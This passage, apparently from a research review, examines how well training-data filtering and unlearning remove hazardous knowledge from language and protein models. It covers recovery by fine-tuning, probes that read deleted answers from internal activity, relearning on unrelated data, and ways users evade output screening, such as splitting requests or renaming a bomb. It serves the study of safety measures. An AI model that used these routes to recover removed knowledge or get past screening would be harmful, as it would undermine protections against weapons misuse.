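The same measurements also improved the unfiltered model, to about 0.305, so the gap between models with equal training narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091, about a fifth. Much of the benefit was evidently common to both models, which may have learned from the measurements how to use what they already knew to rank laboratory results. Extra multiple-choice practice had a similar effect on the language models of O'Brien and colleagues.

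The 63% figure is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how useful the filtered model could become to someone with permitted data. Comparing equally trained models is a better way to judge whether the missing knowledge came back, and by that measure most of it did not. Someone with access to the removed data can restore performance with little compute at all the sizes tested.

### How far the results apply to text

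The researchers trained each model only once, so some differences between model sizes could be due to chance. They also tested only one design. Protein models that look up related sequences when making a prediction might lose less from filtering, because the lookup could supply the missing information. The researchers trained their models for less time than the original ESM-2, and the gap in viral error was still widening when training ended, so longer training would probably widen it further.

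None of the three tests measures harm. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet links biological risk to changes in error or correlation. A model could lose much of its average accuracy on viral proteins and still be useful for one dangerous task, or keep its accuracy and not be useful for any.

The loss probably grows with model size in domains other than proteins, since filtering text has produced the same trend in models with a different design and training task. The result for homologues is also relevant to text, because a developer who removes documents by subject label leaves closely related material under other labels, and a larger model may learn more from that material than a smaller one.

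The finding of weak transfer between virus families is harder to apply to text. A web page about a cattle disease may mention how a human virus spreads, and a textbook may explain a principle that covers both, but a protein sequence contains no statements about other proteins. ESM-2 also cannot reason in writing, because it only fills in hidden amino acids. The protein experiments therefore do not test deduction or explicit reasoning, which language models can use in addition to transfer.

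The exact sequence of a viral protein is also partly an accident of evolution, so it is more like an arbitrary fact than a systematic one. Weak transfer between virus families is therefore better evidence of what happens when a developer removes arbitrary details than of what happens when the removed material follows the same rule as the retained material, as it did in chess.

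## How to estimate what a model can still infer

A model's score on a withheld subject reflects what it has inferred, but also lucky guesses, clues in the wording of the questions and text that the filter missed. After unlearning, the score also includes facts that the model never lost. An estimate of what a model can still infer has to separate inference from these other sources. It also has to specify the model, because two models can infer different things from the same data.

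### Information in the data and information a model can use

Suppose one of four equally likely laboratories made a discovery, and a developer has removed every readable statement of which one it was. One retained document names the laboratory, but in a cipher that would take an impractical amount of computing to break. A language model without the key learns nothing from this document, while a reader with the key would gain two bits of information, since each bit halves the number of possibilities.

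The standard measure, *mutual information*, gives this document two bits. If Y is the withheld fact, X is the retained data and H is uncertainty in bits, then

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, who could break the cipher. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reasoner with a limited set of predictors V, such as all models of a certain kind. They define *usable information* as

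I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve with the data, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can achieve without the data. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor assigned to the correct answer. For models that can't break the cipher, both terms are two bits, so their difference, the usable information, is zero.

Processing the data can't increase its mutual information with the fact, but it can increase the usable information, as Xu and colleagues point out. For example, decrypting text makes it much easier to use. A chain of thought can have a similar effect when it turns two facts that a model can't combine at once into an intermediate step it can use.

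To check whether data carry information about a fact, one can ask whether the data would be different if the fact were different. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) applies this idea to a model's weights. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had fully removed that date, the weights would be the same had the founding year been 1949, apart from random variation in training. The same question works for retained data. If City 50337 had been Tokyo, all its distances to other cities would have changed, whereas a different last digit in a deleted telephone number would probably change nothing in the retained data.

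Residual inferable knowledge is the usable information that the retained data contains about the withheld facts, for a given model and amount of reasoning. Researchers estimate it as an average over a list of facts. According to Xu and colleagues, the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Mutual information, by contrast, is hard to estimate for complex data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single items, which can be negative when a model would have done better to ignore the data.

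### Accuracy and probability

The simplest estimate compares a model's closed-book accuracy with guessing. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate c, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c, and therefore

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, an accuracy of 40% gives k = 20%. The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that could only rule out two wrong options on each question would score 50% and seem to know a third of the answers.

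The probability that a model gives to the correct answer also captures partial knowledge. Researchers can compare it with the probability from a counterfactual model:

information gained = log₂(probability from the model / probability from the counterfactual model)

If the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, the model has gained one bit. The meaning of that gain depends on the counterfactual model. Comparing an unlearned model with one trained without the explicit statements measures how much the unlearned model has kept. To measure inference, the counterfactual model must also be trained without the indirect traces. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) uses a similar ratio for unlearned classifiers. It slightly alters the deleted examples and compares how often the unlearned model and a retrained one classify them correctly. A ratio above 1 indicates that some knowledge remains.

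A model may also give low probability to a right answer only because it has stopped writing the subject's vocabulary, in which case it gives low probability to wrong answers too. *Beyond Data Filtering* therefore trains a simple correction to the model's score for each token before measuring its predictions. Similarly, Rathi and Radford note that loss masking acts directly on the quantity that a prediction test measures, so they added multiple-choice and free-form questions to get a fairer comparison.

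### The compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford derive the compute slowdown from the way prediction error falls as training compute grows. For unfiltered models, the error L on forget-domain text roughly follows a power law in compute C:

L_unfiltered(C) = k × C^(−α)

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C_f has error L_f. An unfiltered model reaches the same error with a smaller amount of compute, C_b, which satisfies k × C_b^(−α) = L_f. The slowdown is

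C_f / C_b = (L_f / L_unfiltered(C_f))^(1/α)

Their appendix gives the inverse ratio, C_b / C_f, so a slowdown of 7,000 would appear there as 1/7,000. In practice, they interpolate between the unfiltered models they trained instead of fitting one line to all of them.

The slowdown is very sensitive to the slope α because its exponent is 1/α. For example, if filtering raises the error by 20%, the slowdown is 1.2^10, or about 6, when α is 0.1, and 1.2^20, or about 38, when α is 0.05. A larger slowdown in one subject than in another therefore doesn't show that the model answers fewer questions about the first subject. The measure also averages over all the words in the test text, so a model that can't predict drug names could have a large slowdown even if it can still infer how the drugs work.

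Marosi and Antal avoid some of these problems by comparing models that predict everything outside the withheld skill equally well. For chess, they found a simple relation between a model trained on all the examples of a skill, a model trained on none, and a model trained on a fraction f:

odds(f) = f × odds(all) + (1 − f) × odds(none)

For 15 small chess models trained on 5% to 70% of the examples, the relation predicted the odds of a legal reply to check with a typical error of about 4%. A developer could use it to estimate the effect of a filter that misses some examples, without training a model for every possible miss rate. The relation was much less accurate for six skills in other domains, where the predicted odds were typically off by a factor of between 1.3 and 5.5 unless the researchers fitted the relation to the data.

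### Lists of facts and hints

When facts follow from one another by strict rules, a developer doesn't need to run a model to estimate what it can still infer. The developer lists the retained facts, computes their deductive closure (every fact that the rules derive from them) and calculates the share of withheld facts it contains. This estimate can be too low because it ignores facts missing from the list and evidence that only makes a withheld fact likely. It can also be too high for a particular model, which may fail to make some of the deductions.

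Another method is to give a model progressively more help and record the smallest hint that lets it succeed, as Zhao and colleagues did with deleted algorithms. In simple cases, the size of the hint can be measured in bits. If there were 64 equally likely approaches and a hint narrowed them to four, the hint would supply four of the six bits needed, and the model would have to supply the other two. But nobody can list the possible approaches to most real problems, and the result depends heavily on which hints their writer considers small.

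### The cost of recovery

A model that is close to having a skill should need little training to acquire it. Recovery cost measures how much further training a filtered or unlearned model needs to match an untouched one. Because researchers test the model only at intervals during this training, Maiwald and colleagues report the cost in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* as a range of compute, which they convert into dollars.

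A model that does worse on a test of current performance can need less training to recover the removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained filtered models on medical text until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. They did the same with a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activity on the forbidden subject. The unlearned model started with by far the worst predictions, yet at 1.8 billion parameters it needed the fewest tokens to recover. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

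A model may learn the removed knowledge in few training steps only because it learns everything quickly. Deeb and Roger object that earlier tests of this kind had no reliable baseline for deciding how many training steps indicate hidden knowledge. Marosi and Antal built such a baseline for chess by relabelling the correct replies to check with a fixed scramble. Untrained models took about as long to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Models that already played chess, but had never trained on replies to check, needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Their other training had therefore made this skill in particular easier to learn.

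Low test scores poorly predicted how quickly models would recover a withheld skill. Marosi and Antal took 207 runs in which models scored near the minimum on the skill and tried to predict which of two models would recover it faster. The models' current scores ordered 53% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. A measure based on how well the model predicted everything else, and how good a fully trained model was at that stage, ordered 85% correctly.

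Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to express what further training teaches in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record its surprise at the correct answer. They then subtract the average surprise of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

excess = sum over examples of (surprise before training on the example − final average surprise)

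Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and their surprise falls from 2 bits per example to 0.2. If one model makes all of its improvement after five examples, its excess is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. If the other improves steadily to the end, its excess is about 90 bits. The first pattern suggests that training brought out something the model already had, but it doesn't prove this. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes reveal a lot about an underlying rule, and that learning the answer format also produces quick early gains.

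### Inferred, or never lost?

None of these numbers shows why an unlearned model can still answer. The model may have inferred the deleted fact from others, in which case the developer has to deal with those supporting facts. Or the unlearning may only have hidden the fact, which means the deletion method failed.

Deeb and Roger devised a test for hidden knowledge. They divide the facts that a developer tried to remove into two groups that provide no evidence about each other, such as the dates of unrelated events. They then train the unlearned model on one group and test it on the other. If the model can answer questions about the second group, it can't have learned those answers from the new training, so it must have kept them.

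They applied this mainly to Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They tried RMU, a combination of gradient ascent with ordinary training on text to keep, and training on wrong answers. Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, in models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. The rate includes lucky guesses, but removing them wouldn't change the conclusion. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores would still leave a recovery rate of about 83%.

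Two controls support the test. In one, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. Its accuracy never exceeded 31.2%, so training on some birthdays did little to reveal others. The small excess over the 25% expected from guessing may be due to chance, because they picked the best of several settings and their margin of error was 5.5 points. In the other control, they taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half had to still contain the knowledge. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

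The results were different for birthdays that a model had learned through fine-tuning and then unlearned in the usual way. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods, close to the rate expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger conclude that testing with facts learned through fine-tuning can make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is. Many unlearning experiments use invented facts taught this way.

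The test can't prove that a fact is gone, because each fact might be hidden in a different way, in which case revealing some wouldn't reveal the rest. It also works only with facts that don't imply one another. That excludes skills such as programming, where learning half of the material helps with the other half, and the facts that matter most for inference. For example, the test can show that a model never lost an arbitrary date, but not whether it could have deduced that Wyatt is Camila's child.

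### Answers in the internal activity

A researcher can also look for the deleted answer in the model's internal activity. *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the answer can survive there without affecting the output. A model's last layer turns the internal activity into a score for each possible token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an answer encoded in a direction that raises all scores equally has no effect on what the model writes. The paper proves that unlearning can reduce the leakage in the output to zero while the internal activity keeps any amount of information.

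To measure how much deleted knowledge remained inside unlearned models, researchers trained a new output layer, called a probe, on the activity at each layer. They trained the probe on 80% of the deleted questions and answers, then had it answer the other 20%. One question, from a set of news articles, was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The unlearned model answered 2004, but a probe on one of its last layers gave the correct year, 2005. On invented biographies, probes recovered more than the models' own answers revealed for nearly all unlearning methods. Probes also recovered substantial biological knowledge from models whose written answers showed almost none of it.

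Measured leakage also rose when models were asked repeatedly. On the invented biographies, a model unlearned with negative preference optimization gave the deleted answer 18.6% of the time when it answered once, but measured leakage reached 75.9% over 64 sampled answers. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison model that was never trained on the biographies. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would have a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. Measured leakage was 96.7% for the RMU model and 84.3% for the original model, presumably because the RMU model's answers varied more and not because it retained more information.

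The probes have a similar weakness. The biographies include about 20 questions for each author, so a held-out question may be about an author whose other answers the probe has learned. The probe could then have inferred the answer from those instead of finding it in the model. The main results don't include probes of a model that never learned the biographies, which would show how much a probe can recover by learning and guessing alone.

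*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about two of the same methods, RMU and negative preference optimization. Its readout detects answers that models have learned to conceal, but it detects answers deleted by these two methods no more often than answers the model never knew. The paper counts knowledge as erased if no prompt can recover it while the weights stay unchanged, and it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of what these methods remove.

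The theory of usable information suggests how both results could be right. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that activity encoding an answer in a very convoluted form can contain a lot of total information but little that a simple probe can use. Each probe therefore measures only the information it can use. RMU looked secure in earlier tests with simple probes that only chose between options, but the probes that wrote whole answers recovered much more. A stronger probe may find knowledge that a weaker one misses, but it can also do more of the inference itself.

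A probe can show that a model still distinguishes deleted material, but not that the model can answer questions about it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) trains one probe on the original model and another on the unlearned one to recognise deleted examples. If both probes are about 90% confident, the audit rates the example as high risk. If only the first is confident, it counts the unlearning as successful.

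Sometimes no probe is necessary because the model's chain of thought reveals what it can still infer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), the unlearning method RMU reduced the accuracy of a reasoning model's final answers about hazardous subjects, but the model's chain of thought still contained sensitive content. A test that grades only final answers would miss this content.

### Recovery after unrelated training

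If a model recovers a deleted fact after training on data that carries no information about it, the model can't have learned or inferred the fact from that data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Llama 2 that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. The researchers made it unlearn the facts about ten of them, then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. One set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the deleted questions.

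The questions about different authors restored the forgotten names much more effectively, even though they mention none of the forgotten authors. If the model had been inferring the names, the other set would probably have worked better, because it includes them. Someone who reads that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City can work out which author a question about Kuwait City refers to. The questions about different authors seem to have reversed a learned tendency not to answer questions of that form.

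Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark in which training on related subjects had restored more knowledge than training on unrelated ones. The benchmark had used more training steps for some datasets than for others and measured recovery at one fixed point. When the researchers allowed every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the difference disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as text about the books. The benchmark's score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the original model's, so part of that gain could come from the model returning to its original style.

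Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied the effect in two-layer networks small enough to inspect. Each network learned to recognise several combinations of input variables. The researchers erased one combination and then trained the network only on the others, which in the main experiment shared no variables with it. The erased combination came back within 60 passes through the data in 46% of runs when it had been erased by gradient ascent, and in 83% when it had been erased by the task vector method. It never came back in a "student" network trained to imitate the original network on only the other combinations.

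The difference comes from the weights. Both unlearning methods had left the erased combination's pattern almost intact, and the later training moved the weights back towards their original values. The student had never formed the pattern. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but O'Brien and colleagues found the same contrast between circuit breaking and filtering when they trained their models further on Wikipedia.

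### Comparing with a model that never had the data

A model trained from scratch on data without explicit statements of a fact can't have retained those statements. If it answers questions about the fact correctly more often than guessing and clues in the test would explain, it must have inferred some of the answers or learned them from fragments the filter missed. A model trained on all the data and then put through unlearning could answer correctly for the same reasons, or because the unlearning didn't remove the fact. If the two models are otherwise alike, the difference between their scores is an estimate of what the unlearning left behind.

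The unlearned model and the model that never had the data have to match in size, training and all other data, because a stronger model would infer more. Even then, the comparison may underestimate how much knowledge the unlearned model kept. Unlearning can damage a model's reasoning, so the unlearned model may infer less than the other one.

To separate inference from guessing and test clues, researchers must also compare the model with one whose training data lacks the indirect traces as well. Dai and colleagues removed the indirect evidence for grammatical rules but left the direct evidence in. For a large subject, researchers first have to find the traces, and removing them may also remove much of the surrounding subject. Part of the gap between the two models would then reflect lost background knowledge rather than lost evidence for the particular facts.

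### Flaws in multiple-choice tests

A model can score above chance on some tests without any knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the standard four-option biology test, where random guessing scores 25%. After the correction for chance, a score of 46% would imply knowledge of 28% of the answers, even if the model had none. Correct answers are probably longer because question writers add qualifications to make them accurate.

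Dropping questions that models can answer from the options alone removes many such clues, and the cloze test removes more. For the cloze test, O'Brien and colleagues adjusted each answer's probability for its length and left out questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with "All of the above" as an answer. They also optimised disturbances to the models' internal activity to make the models answer 32 practice questions correctly. These disturbances raised filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test, so the researchers suspect that the models had learned tricks for the format and no biology.

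Other flaws lead developers to underestimate a model's knowledge. Before Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to answer multiple-choice questions, the models scored 23% on a general set of such questions, about the same as guessing. Afterwards they scored 66% on questions they had not been trained on. Much of that gain probably came from learning to handle the format. A developer who tested the models only before fine-tuning might have concluded that they had none of the knowledge being tested.

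Overlap between questions makes results look more certain than they are. If a model can answer four questions with the same inference, those four results provide little more evidence than one. Deeb and Roger had to remove WMDP questions that relied on the same information before using the set.

### A worked estimate

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer filters a subject out of the training data and writes 420 four-option questions, each about a different withheld fact. The filtered model answers 198 correctly, or 47.1%. Correcting for chance gives (47.1 − 25) / 75, which suggests the model knows 29% of the facts.

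The developer then searches the retained data and finds that it still states 20 of the facts. The filtered model had answered 18 of the 20 questions about those facts correctly. Because these questions measure what the filter missed rather than what the model can infer, the developer drops all 20. Two other models of the same size also answer the remaining 400 questions. The trace-free model was trained without the explicit statements or the indirect traces. The unlearned model was trained on all the data, and the developer then tried to delete the subject from it.

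| Model | Answers immediately | Reasons in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-free | 136 correct (34%) | 148 correct (37%) |
| Filtered | 180 correct (45%) | 220 correct (55%) |
| Unlearned | 240 correct (60%) | not tested |

The trace-free model scores 34%, not 25%, because it exploits clues in the options and rules some of them out with general knowledge. Its score b therefore replaces the guessing rate in the formula:

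share inferred = (a − b) / (1 − b) = (0.45 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 17%

The estimate is uncertain because the number of questions is limited. An accuracy p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.5 percentage points for the filtered model and 2.4 for the trace-free one. Carrying both errors through the formula for the estimate gives a 95% margin of about 9 points. So when it answers immediately, the filtered model has inferred between 7% and 26% of the facts, with a best estimate of 17%. If the questions came in groups of four, with each group depending on a single fact, the margin would roughly double, and the developer couldn't rule out that the model had inferred nothing.

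Using the unlearned model instead would have given an estimate of (0.60 − 0.34) / 0.66, or 39%, but more than half of that is knowledge the unlearning failed to remove. With written reasoning, the estimate for the filtered model rises to (0.55 − 0.37) / 0.63, or 29%. The developer has to retest the trace-free model with reasoning too, because reasoning also helps a model use clues in the answer options.

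### Why a better reasoner may infer more

The 17% figure is for one model answering immediately, so it is not an upper limit. The same model inferred more when it could reason in writing, and a stronger model might infer even more from the same data.

Xu and colleagues prove that if one set of predictors can do everything another set can, its lowest achievable uncertainty about a fact is no higher than the other set's. Adding abilities or reasoning time can therefore reduce the uncertainty that the retained data leave, but can't increase it, as long as the predictor uses the additions well. A new model may still do worse than an older one on a particular test.

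The proof applies to the uncertainty that remains, not to the difference that defines usable information. A stronger model may also guess better without the retained data. If so, the data would add less to what the model knows, even though the model answers more questions correctly. For a developer worried about misuse, how often the model answers correctly matters more than how much of its success came from the retained data.

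Treating a measured share as a lower bound also assumes that the test did not inflate it. In the example, 29% was a poor lower bound for inference because missed fragments and clues in the options raised it. Correcting for both gives 17%, but that estimate still has sampling error, so the bottom of its range, 7%, is a safer minimum.

Researchers can sometimes use experiments on smaller models to predict what larger ones will lose. Marosi and Antal measured how much withholding part of the training signal delayed six skills in models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and predicted the delays at 7 billion parameters with small errors. Each prediction required results from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all the examples. The method also assumes that the larger model learns the same way as the smaller ones.

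The mutual information between the remaining data and the removed knowledge limits how much any model can infer, which is why no reasoner could reliably identify a coin's bias from only ten flips. Researchers can calculate this limit for coins and cities because they generated the data themselves. Nobody knows how to calculate it for a subject such as virology from the documents left after filtering.

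## Filtering and unlearning as safety measures

Developers must decide how to protect a model without knowing how much of the withheld knowledge it could infer. If it can infer some of that knowledge in tests, a developer can remove more of the training data, confine the subject to weights that are easy to delete, make the data harder for others to obtain, or control the deployed model's outputs.

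### Removing the premises as well as the conclusion

If a model can deduce a withheld fact from other facts, the developer can delete some of those too. A few extra deletions may be enough to keep a model from deducing a family relationship, but dangerous scientific conclusions often follow from facts that students and doctors need, so deleting those facts would make the model less useful to them.

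In *Beyond Data Filtering*, researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only the articles classified as biology. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain a lot of biology. The strictly filtered model was worse at biology, as intended, but also at the three neighbouring subjects. The stricter filter did little to slow relearning. When the researchers then trained both models on biology, the weakly filtered one matched an unfiltered model after 85 million tokens, and the strictly filtered one after 92 million.

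Anthropic has weighed the same trade-off for weapons. In 2025 Chen and colleagues reported that a filter had lowered their models' scores on harmful questions without measurable damage to their performance on harmless science. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company, later explained publicly that it had decided against this approach for chemical and biological weapons because removing only the directly relevant information had little effect on what models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei expected that an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists.

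Wei gave no figures, so it is hard to say why Wei's verdict is more pessimistic than that of O'Brien and colleagues, whose model lost little general knowledge despite a broad blocklist. One likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues tested what a 6.9-billion-parameter model could recall, while Anthropic wanted models that could not help with a weapon even when they could search for information.

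### Confining the knowledge to weights that a developer can delete

A developer can also train on the sensitive text but steer what the model learns from it into a small, separate set of weights, and then delete those weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* calls its version *selective gradient masking*. In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers reserved about 3% of the attention heads (the parts of a model that relate words to one another) and 1.6% of the other internal units in each layer for biology. They then treated the training text in three ways:

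| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Most of the text was unlabelled, and some of it was bound to contain biology, which could have spread knowledge of the subject throughout the model. But once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, further text on that subject mostly changes those weights, even without a label.

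The researchers measured how well this works by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights. If a filter had missed the same text, all of it would have leaked, because a model learns normally from any text that a filter misses.

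In the Wikipedia experiment, the method removed more biology than either filter, and the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn it, as many as the strictly filtered model. A model that unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million. The method required about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance. These models were far too small to have dangerous skills, and the researchers judged them only by how well they predicted text.

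#### One module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use a similar idea to get several models from one training run. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. With four subjects, the output of this part of a layer is

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

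Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if the developer has switched on the corresponding module and 0 if not. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared weights learn from only half of the batches. When the model trains on ordinary text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes on, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without one.

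The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Filtering would take five training runs to produce one model without any of these subjects and four that each include one subject. The modular method produced close equivalents of all five in a single run. A developer could switch on any combination of modules, which gives 16 versions. For example, a hospital could use a version with virology but without cybersecurity.

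Roland and colleagues measure removal by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict the sensitive text equally well. A score of 1 means nothing is missing, and 0.6 means the model matches an ordinary one 60% of the way through training. When the researchers removed half the labels, the filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, and the modular model scored 0.60. Removal therefore worked better in the modular model when labeling missed some text, but the model still predicted the sensitive text quite well.

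Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtering removed relatively more as models grew, although they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. This extends the trend that Rathi and Radford found up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model learns mostly general language from virology text, and can learn that from other text too, while a large model learns more virology.

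They tested durability only mildly, retraining each model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject, compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant. A developer who publishes the weights has to delete the modules, because a user could switch them back on.

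Both methods deal with missed fragments, but neither study tested whether a model could reconstruct the subject by inference from its remaining weights. For instance, a model would presumably learn the distances to City 50337 in its shared weights. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them by any method.

### Restricting who can obtain the data

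A developer's filter protects only that developer's model, and if the weights are public, anyone who has the removed data can train the model on it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* therefore says that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. It cites an experiment in which Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Fine-tuning on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses restored some of the missing abilities. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) also calls filtering too weak to be the only protection for such models.

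Access controls apply to the data itself. A database could let anyone download ordinary sequences but require researchers to identify themselves and explain their work to get the most dangerous ones. This would also cover models whose developers take no precautions, which are common in biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of other biological AI models.

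Access controls would require scientists to apply and wait, which would probably be hardest on those without a well-known institution behind them. The controls also can't retrieve data that people have already copied, so they are most useful for unpublished measurements.

Filtering and unlearning work best for arbitrary facts. A model can't deduce the exact sequence of a new virus or the result of an unpublished experiment, so it won't know them if the data is withheld. These methods don't stop a model from reaching conclusions that follow from public premises, such as finding a security flaw in a program whose code is online. Some biological data falls in between, because protein models learned a little about viruses from relatives of viral proteins in other organisms.

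### Controlling what a deployed model says

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen what users ask and what the model answers. Screening can stop a dangerous answer whether the model remembered it, worked it out or read it in the prompt. For this reason, Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers need screening even if unlearning works perfectly.

They also point out its limits. Whether a question is dangerous can depend on what the user has asked before or already knows. A user can split a forbidden request into parts that look harmless and combine the answers. A refusal can also reveal information, since a user who is refused an explanation of one chemical recipe learns which recipe is worth pursuing.

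Screening can also fail through simple mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled the blocking and logging of biological content for contractors. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. A model that had never learned the subject would have offered some protection during the lapse.

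Screening does not work for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because users run them themselves and can leave out the screening. Developers can instead train some resistance into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking complemented filtering when a prompt supplied the missing information. None of their defences withstood someone who both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant documents.

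### What developers say about filtering

The most prominent recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still scored higher than its predecessor, so general progress more than made up for the missing data.

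This may not be a test of filtering from the start of training. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base had already learned whatever security knowledge was in Kimi K3's pretraining data, and the small drop is weak evidence of what a model trained without that data would lack.

Other companies have said less. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI had indicated some filtering for GPT-4o and its open-weight model. But it also quotes Stella Biderman, an author of *Deep Ignorance*, as saying that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this work. Without knowing what a company removed and how it tested the result, outsiders can't tell whether its filter resembled the broad ones in published experiments or caught only the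 most obvious documents.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. It finds that filtering protein models' training data is effective and selective, but may not withstand fine-tuning. Kyle O'Brien, lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, has also become more cautious. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts, he worries that the study was too optimistic and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. Another participant, who had seen few open-weight developers discuss filtering, asked which companies he meant.

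### Can a capable model work it out again?

Critics of filtering argue that people developed every existing dangerous technology without a document that explained it, so a sufficiently capable model could do the same. One commenter on O'Brien's posts gives the example of a model that can't answer a question about bombs but can still answer one about a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. The commenter argues that a developer could prevent this only by removing most of physics and chemistry or by weakening the model's reasoning, because the model would reconstruct harmful knowledge with the same abilities it uses for everything else.

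Critics can also cite the "ununlearning" that Shumailov and colleagues describe. Even if a developer has deleted every use of the word "bomb", a user can describe a bomb's properties under another name, and a model that still knows enough chemistry can reason from the description. Shumailov and colleagues did not measure how often this works, but the open-book results of O'Brien and colleagues support the argument for questions whose answers are in the supplied text.

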